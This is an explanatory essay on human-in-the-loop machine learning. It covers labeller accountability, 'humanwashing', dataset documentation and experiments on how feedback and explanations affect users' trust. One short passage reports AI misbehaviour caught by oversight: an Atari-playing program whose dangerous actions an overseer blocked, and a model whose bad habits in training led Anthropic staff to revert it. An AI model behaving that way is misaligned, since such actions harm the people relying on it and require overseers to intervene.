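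Elish's argument suggests comparing the blame a person receives with what they could have known and changed. It does not excuse everyone with limited control. A labeller who clicked at random to finish early would deserve some blame, and so would a recruiter who ignored a clear warning. The Act helps overseers a little, because Article 26 requires deployers to give them the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Its provisions on data and documentation give labellers no equivalent protection.

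### When a human in the loop becomes an excuse

A company can also mention human involvement to avoid questions about its decisions. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They accept that training can form a real loop, but say the loop usually disappears once the program is making decisions. For example, a program can rank an application without anything having to go back to the applicant. They also hold that learning loops are not designed for oversight, so they consider human involvement in training a poor reason to feel safe about the decisions.

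EU law may even encourage the practice. Wilson and colleagues point out that some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company that adds a person to the process might remove a right that applicants would otherwise have. The UK's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, which should rule out automatic approval. But Wilson and colleagues found that suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

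They also cite evidence that having a person check decisions does not reliably correct faults in training. In a review of more than 100 studies, people and AI working together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. However, these averages measure overall performance, and a recruiter could make the rankings slightly worse overall while still preventing a few serious injustices.

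The argument about learning loops is right about most labelling but too general. The overseer in the Atari experiment taught the program and blocked its dangerous actions at the same time. Staff at Anthropic noticed a model's bad habits during training and went back to an earlier copy. In both cases, people could see a problem and act on it because the developers had given them that power.

Wilson and colleagues also claim that systems which learn interactively from people are far from being used where the consequences are serious. That is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI trained it on their clicks. The case still supports their main point, because those users were in the training loop but had no say in the release.

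### Who decides in practice

Formal records show who was supposed to decide, but someone else may have made the decision. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, studied this using diaries and interviews. Two engineers who had built a customer-support chatbot for a software company each wrote a diary of the project, from the first requirements to the preparations for release. The researchers also interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry, each with at least three years' relevant experience. They labelled short passages from both sources by topic and, over five rounds, grouped about 2,300 initial labels into four themes.

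They found that authority often shifted during a project. People negotiated who should decide based on their expertise, the task and how far they trusted the system's output, and they frequently went beyond their official roles. The system's requirements also changed as technical, product and compliance staff discussed them. If the company in the hiring example worked like this, its organisation chart might name the manager as the person who decided on release, even though he had only accepted the engineer's opinion.

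The chatbot project shows what people outside the engineering team can contribute. The first version answered from the company's manuals, but its answers often differed from how support staff solved problems. The engineers redesigned it around human-written procedures and gave the support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot had failed to answer. They could change what the system did without waiting for an engineer, which gave them much more influence than a freelance labeller normally has.

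Documentation helped the teams keep track of decisions and who had made them. But it took time they needed to meet deadlines, and they sometimes gave up rigour for speed. Human evaluation also took so long that they used it selectively, mostly when automatic measurements did not match experience.

This evidence is thin. It comes from one project and eight experts whom the researchers found through their own professional networks. The engineers wrote their diaries afterwards, so they may have remembered their decisions as more orderly than they were, although they checked each other's entries and a third researcher compared the entries with project records. The support staff wrote no diaries. The study describes practices without measuring their effects, so it cannot show that better documentation would have prevented a harmful output.

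A wider review by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reaches a compatible conclusion. It examined 44 studies of tools for monitoring and documenting machine learning. Some tools can automatically block an update if the origin of its data is uncertain. But the tools rarely connected a model's history with the people accountable for it, and many were designs or prototypes untested in realistic conditions. Choosing the studies involved a lot of judgement. Two reviewers read the full texts to decide which to include, and their initial agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

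### What a good record of labelling contains

The Act requires providers to describe their labelling procedures but leaves open how much detail to give. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Mark Díaz, Ian Kivlichan and colleagues, offers a more detailed model. It is a set of questions for developers who pay many people to label a dataset, and it covers five stages of the work:

| Stage | What the developer records | What it could reveal in the hiring example |
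|---|---|---|
| Designing the task | The exact instructions, how the developer chose the wording, and which parts of the task are matters of opinion | The rule about breaks in employment, and the fact that suitability is partly a matter of opinion |
| Choosing labellers | Whose views the task needs, and whether the labellers' backgrounds may have affected their answers | Whether anyone had experience of nursing or of caring for a relative |
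| Choosing a platform | Pay, working conditions and how labellers could contact the developer | Whether the labeller had any way to object |
| Analysing the labels | How the developer judged quality, where labellers disagreed, and how separate answers became one final label | Suspiciously high agreement on CVs with long breaks |
| Releasing and maintaining the data | Possible uses, planned updates, and whether labellers can withdraw their work | Whether the company would correct the old labels after changing the rule |

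The record of disagreements is particularly useful. If three people label each CV and the company keeps only the majority's answer, a CV that all three rejected looks the same as one that two rejected and one accepted, although the second deserves another look. In the hiring example, even the individual votes would have shown little disagreement, because labellers who follow the same strict rule seldom disagree. An auditor would therefore need to see the instructions as well as the votes.

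Detailed records also have drawbacks. Developers have to collect them during the work, since they can't easily reconstruct a labeller's doubts a year later. Information about labellers' backgrounds can show whose views are missing, but it can also identify individuals, especially in a small team. A company could protect labellers by keeping names separate from the labels and giving an investigator access only when necessary.

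The developer answers the questions, but they don't require it to act on what it learns. A labeller might object that the rule is unfair to carers, and the company might keep the rule anyway. The record would still show that someone had raised the problem before release, which would make it much harder for the manager to claim that nobody could have known.

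## Users who teach an email sorter

Unlike the labellers in the hiring example, some people use the program they train. An office worker, for example, may move an email out of the junk folder and hope that the filter will learn. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with about 180 people each, on whether people trust a program more once they have had a say in it. Giving feedback raised people's trust in a poor email sorter, but being asked for detailed feedback could lower their trust in a good one.

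### The sorter and the two kinds of feedback

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They imagined having to sort their boss's emails into two groups, hockey and baseball. They looked at 20 emails that a program had sorted and judged whether the program would be worth using.

The program learns how common each word is in hockey emails and in baseball emails. Suppose "goalie" makes up 1% of the words in the hockey emails it learned from and 0.1% in the baseball emails. Each "goalie" in a new email then multiplies the odds that the email is about hockey by ten. The program combines the effects of all the words and picks the more likely sport.

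In the first experiment, the program had learned from 16 emails and sorted 76.5% of test emails correctly. In the second, it had learned from 200 and sorted 94.4% correctly. Participants saw the weak sorter make five mistakes in 20 emails and the strong one make two.

Half the participants saw an explanation with each email, which highlighted the three words that had influenced the program most. The researchers also varied what participants could tell the program:

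- Some gave no feedback.
- Some gave instance-level feedback, by confirming or correcting the sport.
- Some gave feature-level feedback, by naming the three most useful words in the email and the sport they pointed to.

This made six groups in each experiment. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the sorter would learn from it after the last email, and then asked everyone for ratings on seven-point scales. Nobody saw an updated sorter, and all six groups had watched the same sorting, so differences in trust between them cannot reflect differences in performance.

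### How feedback and explanations changed trust in the weak sorter

The groups reacted very differently to the weak sorter. These are the shares who agreed, at least slightly, that they would trust it and that using it would frustrate them:

| Group | Would trust it | Would feel frustrated |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no feedback | 57% | 50% |
| No explanation, instance-level feedback | 73% | 27% |
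| No explanation, feature-level feedback | 77% | 23% |
| Explanation, no feedback | 30% | 73% |
| Explanation, instance-level feedback | 38% | 62% |
| Explanation, feature-level feedback | 45% | 48% |

With about 30 people in each group, some of these gaps could be due to chance. Smith-Renner and colleagues calculated an F statistic and a p-value for each effect. F compares the differences between groups with the spread of answers within them, so a large F is hard to explain by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations or the feedback had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

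| Rating of the weak sorter | Effect of explanations | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration | Higher (F = 20.05, p < 0.001) | Lower (F = 7.92, p < 0.001) |
| Trust | Lower (F = 14.57, p < 0.001) | Higher (F = 4.27, p = 0.015) |
| Willingness to use it | Lower (F = 19.49, p < 0.001) | Higher, for feature-level feedback (F = 3.76, p = 0.025) |
| Perceived accuracy | Not significant (F = 1.59, p = 0.209) | Lower, for feature-level feedback (F = 4.72, p = 0.010) |
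| Expected improvement | Not significant (F = 1.28, p = 0.259) | Higher, for feature-level feedback (F = 5.29, p = 0.006) |

The researchers ran about 20 such tests per experiment, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. The effects of explanations on trust and frustration are too strong to be due to chance.

Explanations lowered trust by about the same amount whether or not people could give feedback (F = 0.15, p = 0.863), and the pattern for frustration was similar. Smith-Renner and colleagues had expected explanations to annoy people mainly when they could see a fault but not fix it. People's comments suggest that explanations had these effects simply because they showed how bad the sorter was. Of those who saw explanations, 81% complained that the sorter was not good enough, compared with 26% of the others.

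A program trained on only 16 emails will treat some words as important by accident. If "Friday" appears in several hockey emails, the program may highlight it as a sign of hockey, which looks foolish to anyone who knows the sport. When participants chose their own words, 77% of those words were not among the program's top three.

The lower trust was therefore probably better calibrated. The sorter misfiled almost a quarter of the boss's email, and the explanations helped people see that it did not deserve much trust. The rise in trust after feedback is harder to judge. People had seen no improvement, but they had been promised one, and the program would have improved if the researchers had applied the feedback.

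That promise may also explain why people who gave feature-level feedback trusted the weak sorter more but thought it less accurate. Participants judged accuracy by whether the program could tell the two sports apart, and trust by whether they would rely on it for their boss's emails. People who had just picked out 60 useful words had to look closely at the program's mistakes, but may also have expected it to make fewer in future. Smith-Renner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

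### Why detailed feedback could lower trust in the strong sorter

People were less frustrated with the strong sorter, and neither feedback nor explanations significantly changed their frustration. The explanations now showed sensible words, and 80% of the people who saw them called the program good enough, compared with 65% of those who did not. Those who saw explanations also felt they understood the program better, although this result was only just significant.

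Neither feedback alone (F = 2.59, p = 0.078) nor explanations alone (F = 2.00, p = 0.159) had a clear effect on trust in the strong sorter, but the effect of feedback depended on whether people saw an explanation (F = 5.69, p = 0.004). Among people who saw no explanation, 90% of those who gave no feedback would trust the sorter, compared with 63% of those who gave feature-level feedback. Among people who saw explanations, feature-level feedback did not lower trust in this way, and 83% of those who gave it would trust the sorter.

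Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may not want to give detailed feedback without knowing why the program needs it or what would help. The request itself may also have made a good program look unfinished. They advise designers not to ask for detailed feedback without an explanation, and not to show explanations without a way to respond. The evidence for the first piece of advice is thin, because only the difference between 90% and 63% was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

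The people who gave these ratings also had nothing at stake, because they were not handling the emails for a real boss. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) finds that correcting errors can lower trust and attributes the conflicting results to whether a task has one right answer.

### What the feedback was worth

After the experiments, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied each person's feedback to a copy of the sorter. With instance-level feedback, they added the 20 emails and the participant's labels to the training data. With feature-level feedback, they raised each chosen word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant had named and lowered it by 20% for the other. In the "goalie" example, the two shares would change from 1% and 0.1% to 1.2% and 0.08%, so the word would count 15 to 1 for hockey instead of 10 to 1.

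| | Accuracy before | After instance-level feedback | After feature-level feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sorter | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong sorter | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The weak sorter gained 7.1 percentage points from instance-level feedback and 9.7 from feature-level feedback, while the strong sorter gained 0.7 and 1.4. The strong sorter gained less partly because 20 more emails added only a tenth to its training set of 200, but more than doubled the weak sorter's set of 16. It also had fewer mistakes left to correct. Feature-level feedback removed about 41% of the weak sorter's errors and 25% of the strong sorter's.

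Feature-level feedback therefore improved the weak sorter by about half a percentage point per email, and the strong one by less than a tenth of a point. It improved both sorters more per email than instance-level feedback did. But naming three words probably takes longer than confirming a label, so its advantage per minute may be smaller.

Participants did not foresee this difference. On a scale from "much worse" to "much better", they rated the improvement they expected at an average of 5.2 out of 7 for the weak sorter and 5.0 for the strong one. Showing people the sorter's top words as an explanation made almost no difference to how much their feedback improved it.

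### Expecting a program to improve by itself

Of the 60 participants who gave no feedback on the weak sorter, 47% still expected it to do better on new emails. Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed participants an email that the sorter had misfiled earlier and asked how it would file the same email now. In the groups without feedback, 53% predicted that it would get the email right, compared with 82% of those who had given feedback.

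Seventeen of the 60 participants said they believed the program would learn from its own mistakes, and one person in the second experiment wrote that the machine "gains consciousness". Only 13% of the 60 gave the correct reason for expecting no change, that the program had nothing to learn from. The researchers found no sign that explanations encouraged the mistaken belief. They had thought this might happen because people who can explain an error usually learn from it.

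The experiment may have exaggerated the mistake. Every participant, including those who gave no feedback, told the researchers the correct sport for each email. The instructions made clear that these answers were not for the program, but some people may reasonably have assumed that someone would use them to improve it. People who are asked about the same email twice may also think that something has changed.

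People make similar assumptions about real products. *Misfitting With AI* (2024) describes blind people who tried to teach Be My AI, an app that describes photographs, by correcting it in its chat. The app described one user's white cane as a hiking pole and continued to do so after the user corrected it. Someone who believes that an app has learned from a correction may stop checking for that error, and so end up worse off than if they had never corrected it. Other participants saw feedback as work, and one thought companies should collect it through paid interviews or surveys.

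A company can prevent some of this by telling users what happens to their feedback. If corrections affect only the current conversation, or go into a future version months later, users need to know that before they decide how much to rely on the next answer.

### Adjusting a forecast is not training a model

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's habit of abandoning a forecasting program once they know it makes mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. Their experiments seem to show that even a little control makes people accept a program.

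In the first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real school students on a mathematics test. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, and could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

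A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who could make no adjustment, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by ten percentiles, 71% for five and 68% for two. The last three shares did not differ significantly (p = 0.809). People seemed to want some control but to care little about how much.

Participants who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, but mainly because more of them used it. A third experiment, with 818 people, let them choose a method after a first round of forecasts. The average errors in the second round were:

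- 17.9 percentiles for those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to ten;
- 18.2 for those who used the model alone;
- 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely;
- 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement.

People chose these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the results suggest that small adjustments did little harm, while unlimited ones made the forecasts worse. People also seemed to think better of the model after having some control over it. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not.

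None of this involved training. Raising a forecast from the 60th percentile to the 65th doesn't change the model, just as releasing an email from quarantine didn't change the spam filter. The user also sees the new forecast before submitting it, and the ten-percentile limit keeps any mistake small. When feedback trains a model, users normally can't see its effect before they submit it, and there is normally no such limit on their mistakes.

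The work by Dietvorst and colleagues therefore does not show whether training a model makes people more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, a later study by Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova, comes closer because it let some people make choices about how a model would be trained. Choosing the training algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but changing the information it learned from did not. Combining control over training with the power to adjust forecasts worked no better than either one alone. The study only partly reproduced the earlier finding about adjustments.

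Other researchers have had more success repeating it. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose it from 51.1% to 73.9% (p = 0.003). Graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day made no significant difference (63.9% chose the model with them and 60.2% without). The study was too small to rule out a slight benefit from the graphs, but the result fits Smith-Renner and colleagues' finding that explanations do not automatically persuade people.

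Greater willingness to use a program does not always lead to better decisions. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment with 292 people in which being able to monitor and adjust an algorithm's recommendations raised the preference for it by seven percentage points. But participants were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, and overall accuracy fell.

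In these experiments, people accepted an imperfect model because they could move its forecasts by two percentiles, and they trusted a weak email sorter more after giving it feedback that had not yet changed anything. This creates a temptation for developers, because a feedback button that does nothing could have much the same effect.

### Can users tell whether an update helped?

Even when a company uses the feedback, the program may get worse, because a user's corrections may suit one situation and cause mistakes in others. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can notice this.

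They recruited 308 people online and kept the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. Participants trained an agent that moved around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. A blue ball added four points and a green ball added two. A red ball subtracted two points, lava subtracted three, and each step subtracted a tenth of a point, so an agent that collected one blue and one green ball in 20 steps scored four points.

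The training had five rounds. In each, the participant watched the agent play, reviewed its moves and supplied a better one wherever they disagreed. A program then compared these corrections with the behaviour of several agents the researchers had trained in advance, and offered the one whose moves matched them most often. Each update therefore swapped one agent for another, which is simpler than retraining.

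The researchers warned everyone that an update could make the agent worse. They then divided participants into four groups:

| Group | What they saw after each update | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A message that the agent had changed | None, because the update took effect automatically |
| Same board | Old and new agents on the board where the participant had given corrections | Accept or reject |
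| Random board | Old and new agents on a randomly chosen board | Accept or reject |
| Contrasting board | Old and new agents on a board where their scores differed most | Accept or reject |

In the first group, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board where the person had corrected it, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards. Testing on the same board therefore overstates how often updates help, because the program chose the new agent for its agreement with corrections made there.

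Seeing the same board misled participants when an update had failed to improve the agent's average score. They made the right choice only 42.0% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, while those who saw a contrasting board were right 72.7% of the time. A gap this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). When an update had helped, the two groups judged the agent's overall performance about equally well.

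People didn't notice that the same board was a poor guide. They rated it higher than the contrasting board for showing how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55), and they were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration overall. A developer who relied on users' opinions would therefore have no reason to choose the contrasting board, which protects users from bad updates.

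At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a bonus. Those who had seen contrasting boards chose the agent more often, but the difference was significant only against the random-board group (p = 0.02). There was stronger evidence that their trust was well calibrated. In the contrasting-board group, people who relied on the agent had trained better agents than people who chose to play themselves (p = 0.006), and the other groups showed no such difference.

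Unlike the email sorter's users, the participants in the last three groups could refuse an update. Whether they used this option well depended on what the researchers showed them.

Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a formula for the correct score. Developers rarely have such a formula in ordinary use, and if they had a reliable one, they would have less need to ask users which version is better. A more practical method is to look for cases where the two versions behave differently, which doesn't require knowing which is right. An email program could show its user ten messages that the old and new versions would put in different folders, and ask which version to keep.

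## Users who correct a face detector

In the email study, people who gave feedback trusted a weak sorter more. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found the opposite with a program that marks faces in photographs. People who corrected its mistakes trusted it less than people who only said whether it was right. The same researchers published three more experiments in July 2026, but the results support that finding much less than the abstract implies.

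### The 2020 experiment

The 153 participants, all from Amazon Mechanical Turk, each looked at 90 photographs in three rounds of 30. Two-thirds of the photographs showed people, and the rest showed things like animals or empty scenery. The researchers drew boxes on the photographs by hand and presented them as the work of a face detector, so that they could control where the mistakes fell. They put mistakes in 18 photographs. Roughly half were missed faces, and the others were boxes around something else. The researchers chose faces because nobody needs training to see whether a box is in the right place.

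About half the participants corrected the detector. They deleted wrong boxes, drew missing ones, or confirmed that a photograph had no mistakes. The researchers told them the detector would learn from their feedback, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The other participants only answered whether the boxes were right, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team at the end.

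Each participant saw one of three detectors. The first improved from 70% accuracy to 80% and then 90%, the second fell from 90% to 80% and then 70%, and the third stayed at 80%. After each round, participants estimated how accurate the detector had been. At the end, they used seven-point scales to rate whether it was reliable, did as well as a highly competent person, and was easy to follow. The researchers combined these three ratings into a measure of trust.

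The researchers expected people who made corrections to trust the detector more if it improved and less if it did not, because people tend to trust a leader more when the leader listens to them and less when the leader ignores them. Instead, making corrections lowered trust (F = 7.61, p < 0.01) and perceived accuracy (F = 6.99, p < 0.01), and neither effect depended significantly on whether the detector got better or worse.

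Honeycutt and colleagues report the size of each effect as generalised eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the difference between the groups. It was 0.049 for trust and 0.035 for perceived accuracy, or about 5% and 3.5%. The effect on trust corresponds to a gap of almost half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 63% chance that a randomly chosen person who had corrected the detector trusted it less than a randomly chosen person who had not, compared with 50% if correcting made no difference.

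Participants noticed when the detector's accuracy changed. The actual change accounted for about 40% of the variation in how much change they perceived, but it had no significant effect on their trust. Their trust was poorly calibrated, because a detector whose accuracy has risen to 90% deserves more trust than one whose accuracy has fallen to 70%, even if both have made 18 mistakes in total.

People were also easily persuaded that they had taught the detector something, although it used nobody's corrections. Among those who made corrections, people who saw the detector improve were more convinced that it had used their corrections properly than people whose detector stayed at 80%, by nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Even those who saw it get worse were not significantly less convinced than the other two groups. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these people had made most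 of their corrections in the last round, just before the questionnaire, and so remembered contributing a lot. Users' belief that they are training a system is therefore weak evidence that the system is learning from them.

### Why correcting a mistake might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting mistakes makes them more memorable. Participants move on quickly when they agree with the boxes, but have to stop and draw one when they spot a missed face. The mistakes take more time and attention, so they may come to mind more easily when participants estimate the detector's accuracy.

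The effect on memory would not have to be large. A round at 80% accuracy contains 24 photographs that the detector got right and 6 that it got wrong. If users are 1.5 times as likely to remember each mistake as each correct result, the 6 mistakes count as 9, and the detector seems to have been right in 24 of 33 cases, or 73%.

Mistakes can strongly affect trust even when nobody corrects them. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then gave a final answer. They rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed trust more than its successes did, and a failure reduced trust slightly more when the person's own first answer had been right. People using a face detector are often in that position, because almost anyone can see a face it has missed.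 But both groups in the 2020 experiment saw the same obvious mistakes, so this effect could explain one group's lower trust only if drawing the right box made people more aware that they had done better than the detector.

Nobody tested the participants' memory, so the explanation remains a guess. Honeycutt and colleagues mention another possibility, that people found correcting inconvenient. An experiment could separate the two by also asking participants to redraw boxes that were already right, which would add work but spread it over all the photographs. The loss of trust should then shrink if memorable mistakes caused it and grow if inconvenience did.

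The fall in perceived accuracy is easier to judge than the fall in trust, because perceived accuracy can be compared with the detector's true accuracy, while a seven-point trust scale has no correct score. In their later paper, the researchers say the people who made corrections underestimated the detector. If so, correcting it left them with a worse idea of how well it worked, even though they had examined its mistakes more closely than anyone else.

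### Separating the corrections from the promise

One group in the 2020 study corrected boxes and also heard that the detector would learn, while the other did neither. People may have lost trust because of the work of correcting, or because they had been promised a detector that learned and it kept missing obvious faces.

Experiment 1 in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* separates the two by adding the missing combinations. It has 107 participants and a detector that stays at 80%:

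| | Heard that the detector would learn | Heard that the answers were for quality control |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected boxes | Data from 2020 | New data |
| Only judged whether the boxes were right | New data | Data from 2020 |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of correcting, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the promise. Each row and each column contains one old group and one new one, so any general difference between earlier and later participants should largely cancel out in these comparisons. It would not cancel out in a test of whether the promise matters more to people who correct boxes, because that test compares both old groups with both new ones.

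Because it reuses data, Experiment 1 is also not an independent check of the 2020 result it was meant to explain. Judging by the size of the original groups, nearly half of its participants came from the experiment that produced that result.

| Measure | Effect of correcting boxes | Effect of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy | Borderline (F = 3.71, reported as p = 0.050) | Not significant (F = 0.17, p = 0.676) |
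| Perceived change over time | More negative (F = 3.95, p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Experiment 1 does not show what the abstract claims, that feedback on a task with one right answer lowered both trust and perceived accuracy whether or not the system improved. It found no significant effect on trust, and the researchers classed the effect on perceived accuracy as not significant. The reported p-value for accuracy seems slightly too low, since an F of 3.71 with this many participants gives about 0.057. None of the systems in the 2026 experiments improved, so the abstract's claim can only describe the 2020 experiment.

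The one significant result is fragile. With 107 participants, F must reach about 3.93 to be significant, and it was 3.95. At the end, people who had corrected boxes reported a greater decline in the detector than the others did, but their accuracy estimates after each round did not fall significantly faster. Estimates fell in all groups, although the detector's accuracy did not change.

Still, finding no significant effect on trust does not prove that correcting is harmless. If correcting lowered trust as much as it seemed to in 2020, an experiment with 107 people would miss the effect more than a third of the time. The two results are compatible with a real effect smaller than the first experiment suggested.

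The test of the promise that the detector would learn is weakened because not everyone believed it. Those who heard the promise gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether the detector used their feedback correctly, only a little above the neutral point of 4. Users might react more strongly to a company that visibly acted on their corrections or visibly ignored them.

### When people corrected a text classifier

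Experiments 2 and 3 used a different task, in which a program classified short extracts as coming from a computer science or a history textbook and listed the five words that had most influenced each classification. The program was a real model of the same kind as the email sorter. The researchers deliberately gave it faults that a person could correct. They trained it on only the first 70% of each book, so its training data lacked words that first appeared later, and they reversed the meaning of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as a sign of history.

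Participants read three rounds of 15 extracts, and the program was right 80% of the time in every round. One group gave no feedback and believed they were checking the program's quality. A second group corrected the subject when it was wrong and rated how relevant the five words were. A third group also made their own list of the most relevant words. The researchers told the second and third groups that the program would learn between rounds, which again was untrue.

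In Experiment 2, with 144 participants from Mechanical Turk, the kind of feedback had no significant effect on trust (F = 0.85, p = 0.431) or perceived accuracy (F = 0.95, p = 0.389). Experiment 3 repeated the procedure with 94 computer science students, varying the order of the extracts, and again found no significant effect on trust (F = 1.51, p = 0.226) or perceived accuracy (F = 0.87, p = 0.422). The trust test in Experiment 3 may mistakenly include ten students whom the researchers had excluded for poor answers, because its figures match a sample of 104 rather than 94.

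In both experiments, people thought the program was becoming more accurate. Participants in the email study had expected a sorter to improve without feedback. Here, people believed they had seen the program improve, even if they had given no feedback and had no reason to think it was learning.

The belief was much stronger in Experiment 2, where everybody read the extracts in the same order. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in estimated accuracy in Experiment 2, but only 4.5% in Experiment 3. The order of the extracts may explain part of the Experiment 2 result, although the participants differed too. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the program's way of reasoning. The students also rated its lists of words as more relevant in the last round than in the first. If the researchers are right, someone who reviews a program's explanations for twenty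 minutes may think the program has improved when they have only come to accept its reasoning.

### Does it matter whether there is one right answer?

The researchers attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective the feedback is. A photograph either has a face in a given place or does not, so the user is just correcting a machine's mistakes. Which five words best identify a history book is partly a matter of opinion, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program to think as the user does. They point out that studies in which feedback made people like a system more have often let users adjust it to their own preferences.

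The idea is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. Nobody assigned people at random to an objective or a subjective version of the same task, and the two tasks differed in many other ways:

| | Faces (Experiment 1) | Text (Experiments 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 90 photographs | 45 textbook extracts |
| Mistakes | 18 | 9 |
| Average time | 11 minutes | 19 and 24 minutes |
| Reasons for each output | None | Five words |
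| Most detailed feedback | Deleting and drawing boxes | Choosing and ordering words |

The researchers acknowledge that they did not control for subjectivity and that the reasons shown in the text experiments may have contributed to the difference.

It is also uncertain whether the effect of feedback differs between faces and text, because the researchers did not compare the two effects directly. Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, warned against concluding that two effects differ because one result is significant and the other is not. Suppose correcting a model lowers estimates of its accuracy by 10 points in one experiment and by 5 in another, each with a margin of error of 9 points. Only the first result is significant, but the 5-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 13 points, so both experiments may have measured the same effect.

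Correcting boxes had no significant effect on trust in any of the three 2026 experiments. Its only significant effect was on the perceived change over time, and the reports of Experiments 2 and 3 give no result for that question.

The text experiments contain some evidence against the explanation. Every extract clearly came from one subject or the other, so correcting the subject was as objective as correcting a box. If objective corrections lower trust, the second group should have trusted the program less than the group that gave no feedback, but the experiments found no significant difference. Choosing words was not purely subjective either, since a word like "hardware" clearly does not point to history.

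The email study by Smith-Renner and colleagues is a bigger problem for this explanation. If the explanation were right, correcting the sport, which has one right answer, should have worsened users' opinion of the weak sorter. Instead it raised their trust, while the more subjective task of naming useful words lowered the sorter's perceived accuracy.

In a study that the researchers cite in support, Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues (2020, *In Automation We Trust*) asked people to check 25 images that a simulated program had classified, and varied which images they saw. Those who saw only images about which the program was confident changed fewer labels and trusted it more afterwards. Everyone gave feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether giving feedback lowers trust. It does show that the choice of examples affects trust, so active learning may lead users to distrust a program that handles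 most cases well.

### Other ways to explain the conflict with the email study

Several other differences between the studies could account for their results, but none fits everything:

| Possible explanation | Results that fit | Results that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed feedback makes a program's faults more noticeable | Lower perceived accuracy after correcting boxes in 2020, and after naming words for the weak email sorter | Choosing words for the text program had no significant effect |
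| Feedback lowers trust when the program gives no reasons for its output | The face detector in 2020, the strong email sorter and the text program | Feedback raised trust in the weak email sorter even without reasons |
| One study asked about the program's future and the other about its record | Higher trust in the weak email sorter and lower trust in the face detector in 2020 | Naming words lowered trust in the strong email sorter when it gave no reasons |

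The last explanation seems the most promising. People who gave feedback in the email study rated a sorter that was still due to learn from it, so they could reasonably give it credit for future improvements. Smith-Renner and colleagues also reminded them with every email that the sorter had not learned anything yet, so a repeated mistake did not suggest that their feedback had failed. In contrast, people answered questions about the face detector after seeing two supposed updates, and those questions were mostly about how well it worked.

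The same distinction fits the earlier finding that people who named words trusted the weak sorter more but thought it was less accurate. A questionnaire can show more trust or less, depending on whether its questions are about how well a program performs now or how well it might perform later.

The studies also differed in how much extra work feedback required. Everyone in the email study told the researchers the right sport, so instance-level feedback meant little more than passing the same answer to the sorter. In the 2020 experiment, people who made corrections had to delete and draw boxes as well as judge the photograph. That extra work may explain part of the loss of trust, especially among people who do online tasks for money.

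Both papers give designers advice that goes beyond this evidence. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a system could learn from what users already do, such as clicking on search results, so that nobody has to dwell on its mistakes. That could protect trust, but users who do not know they are training a system cannot object to what it learns. The later paper advises developers to use feedback to give users more control over a system, not just to collect corrections. There are good reasons to give users control, but these experiments do not show that doing so prevents a loss of trust.

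The experiments also made feedback compulsory, but most real systems make it optional. The result could be different with voluntary feedback, because people who volunteer a correction may already be annoyed by a mistake, or may be the users who care most about improving the system.

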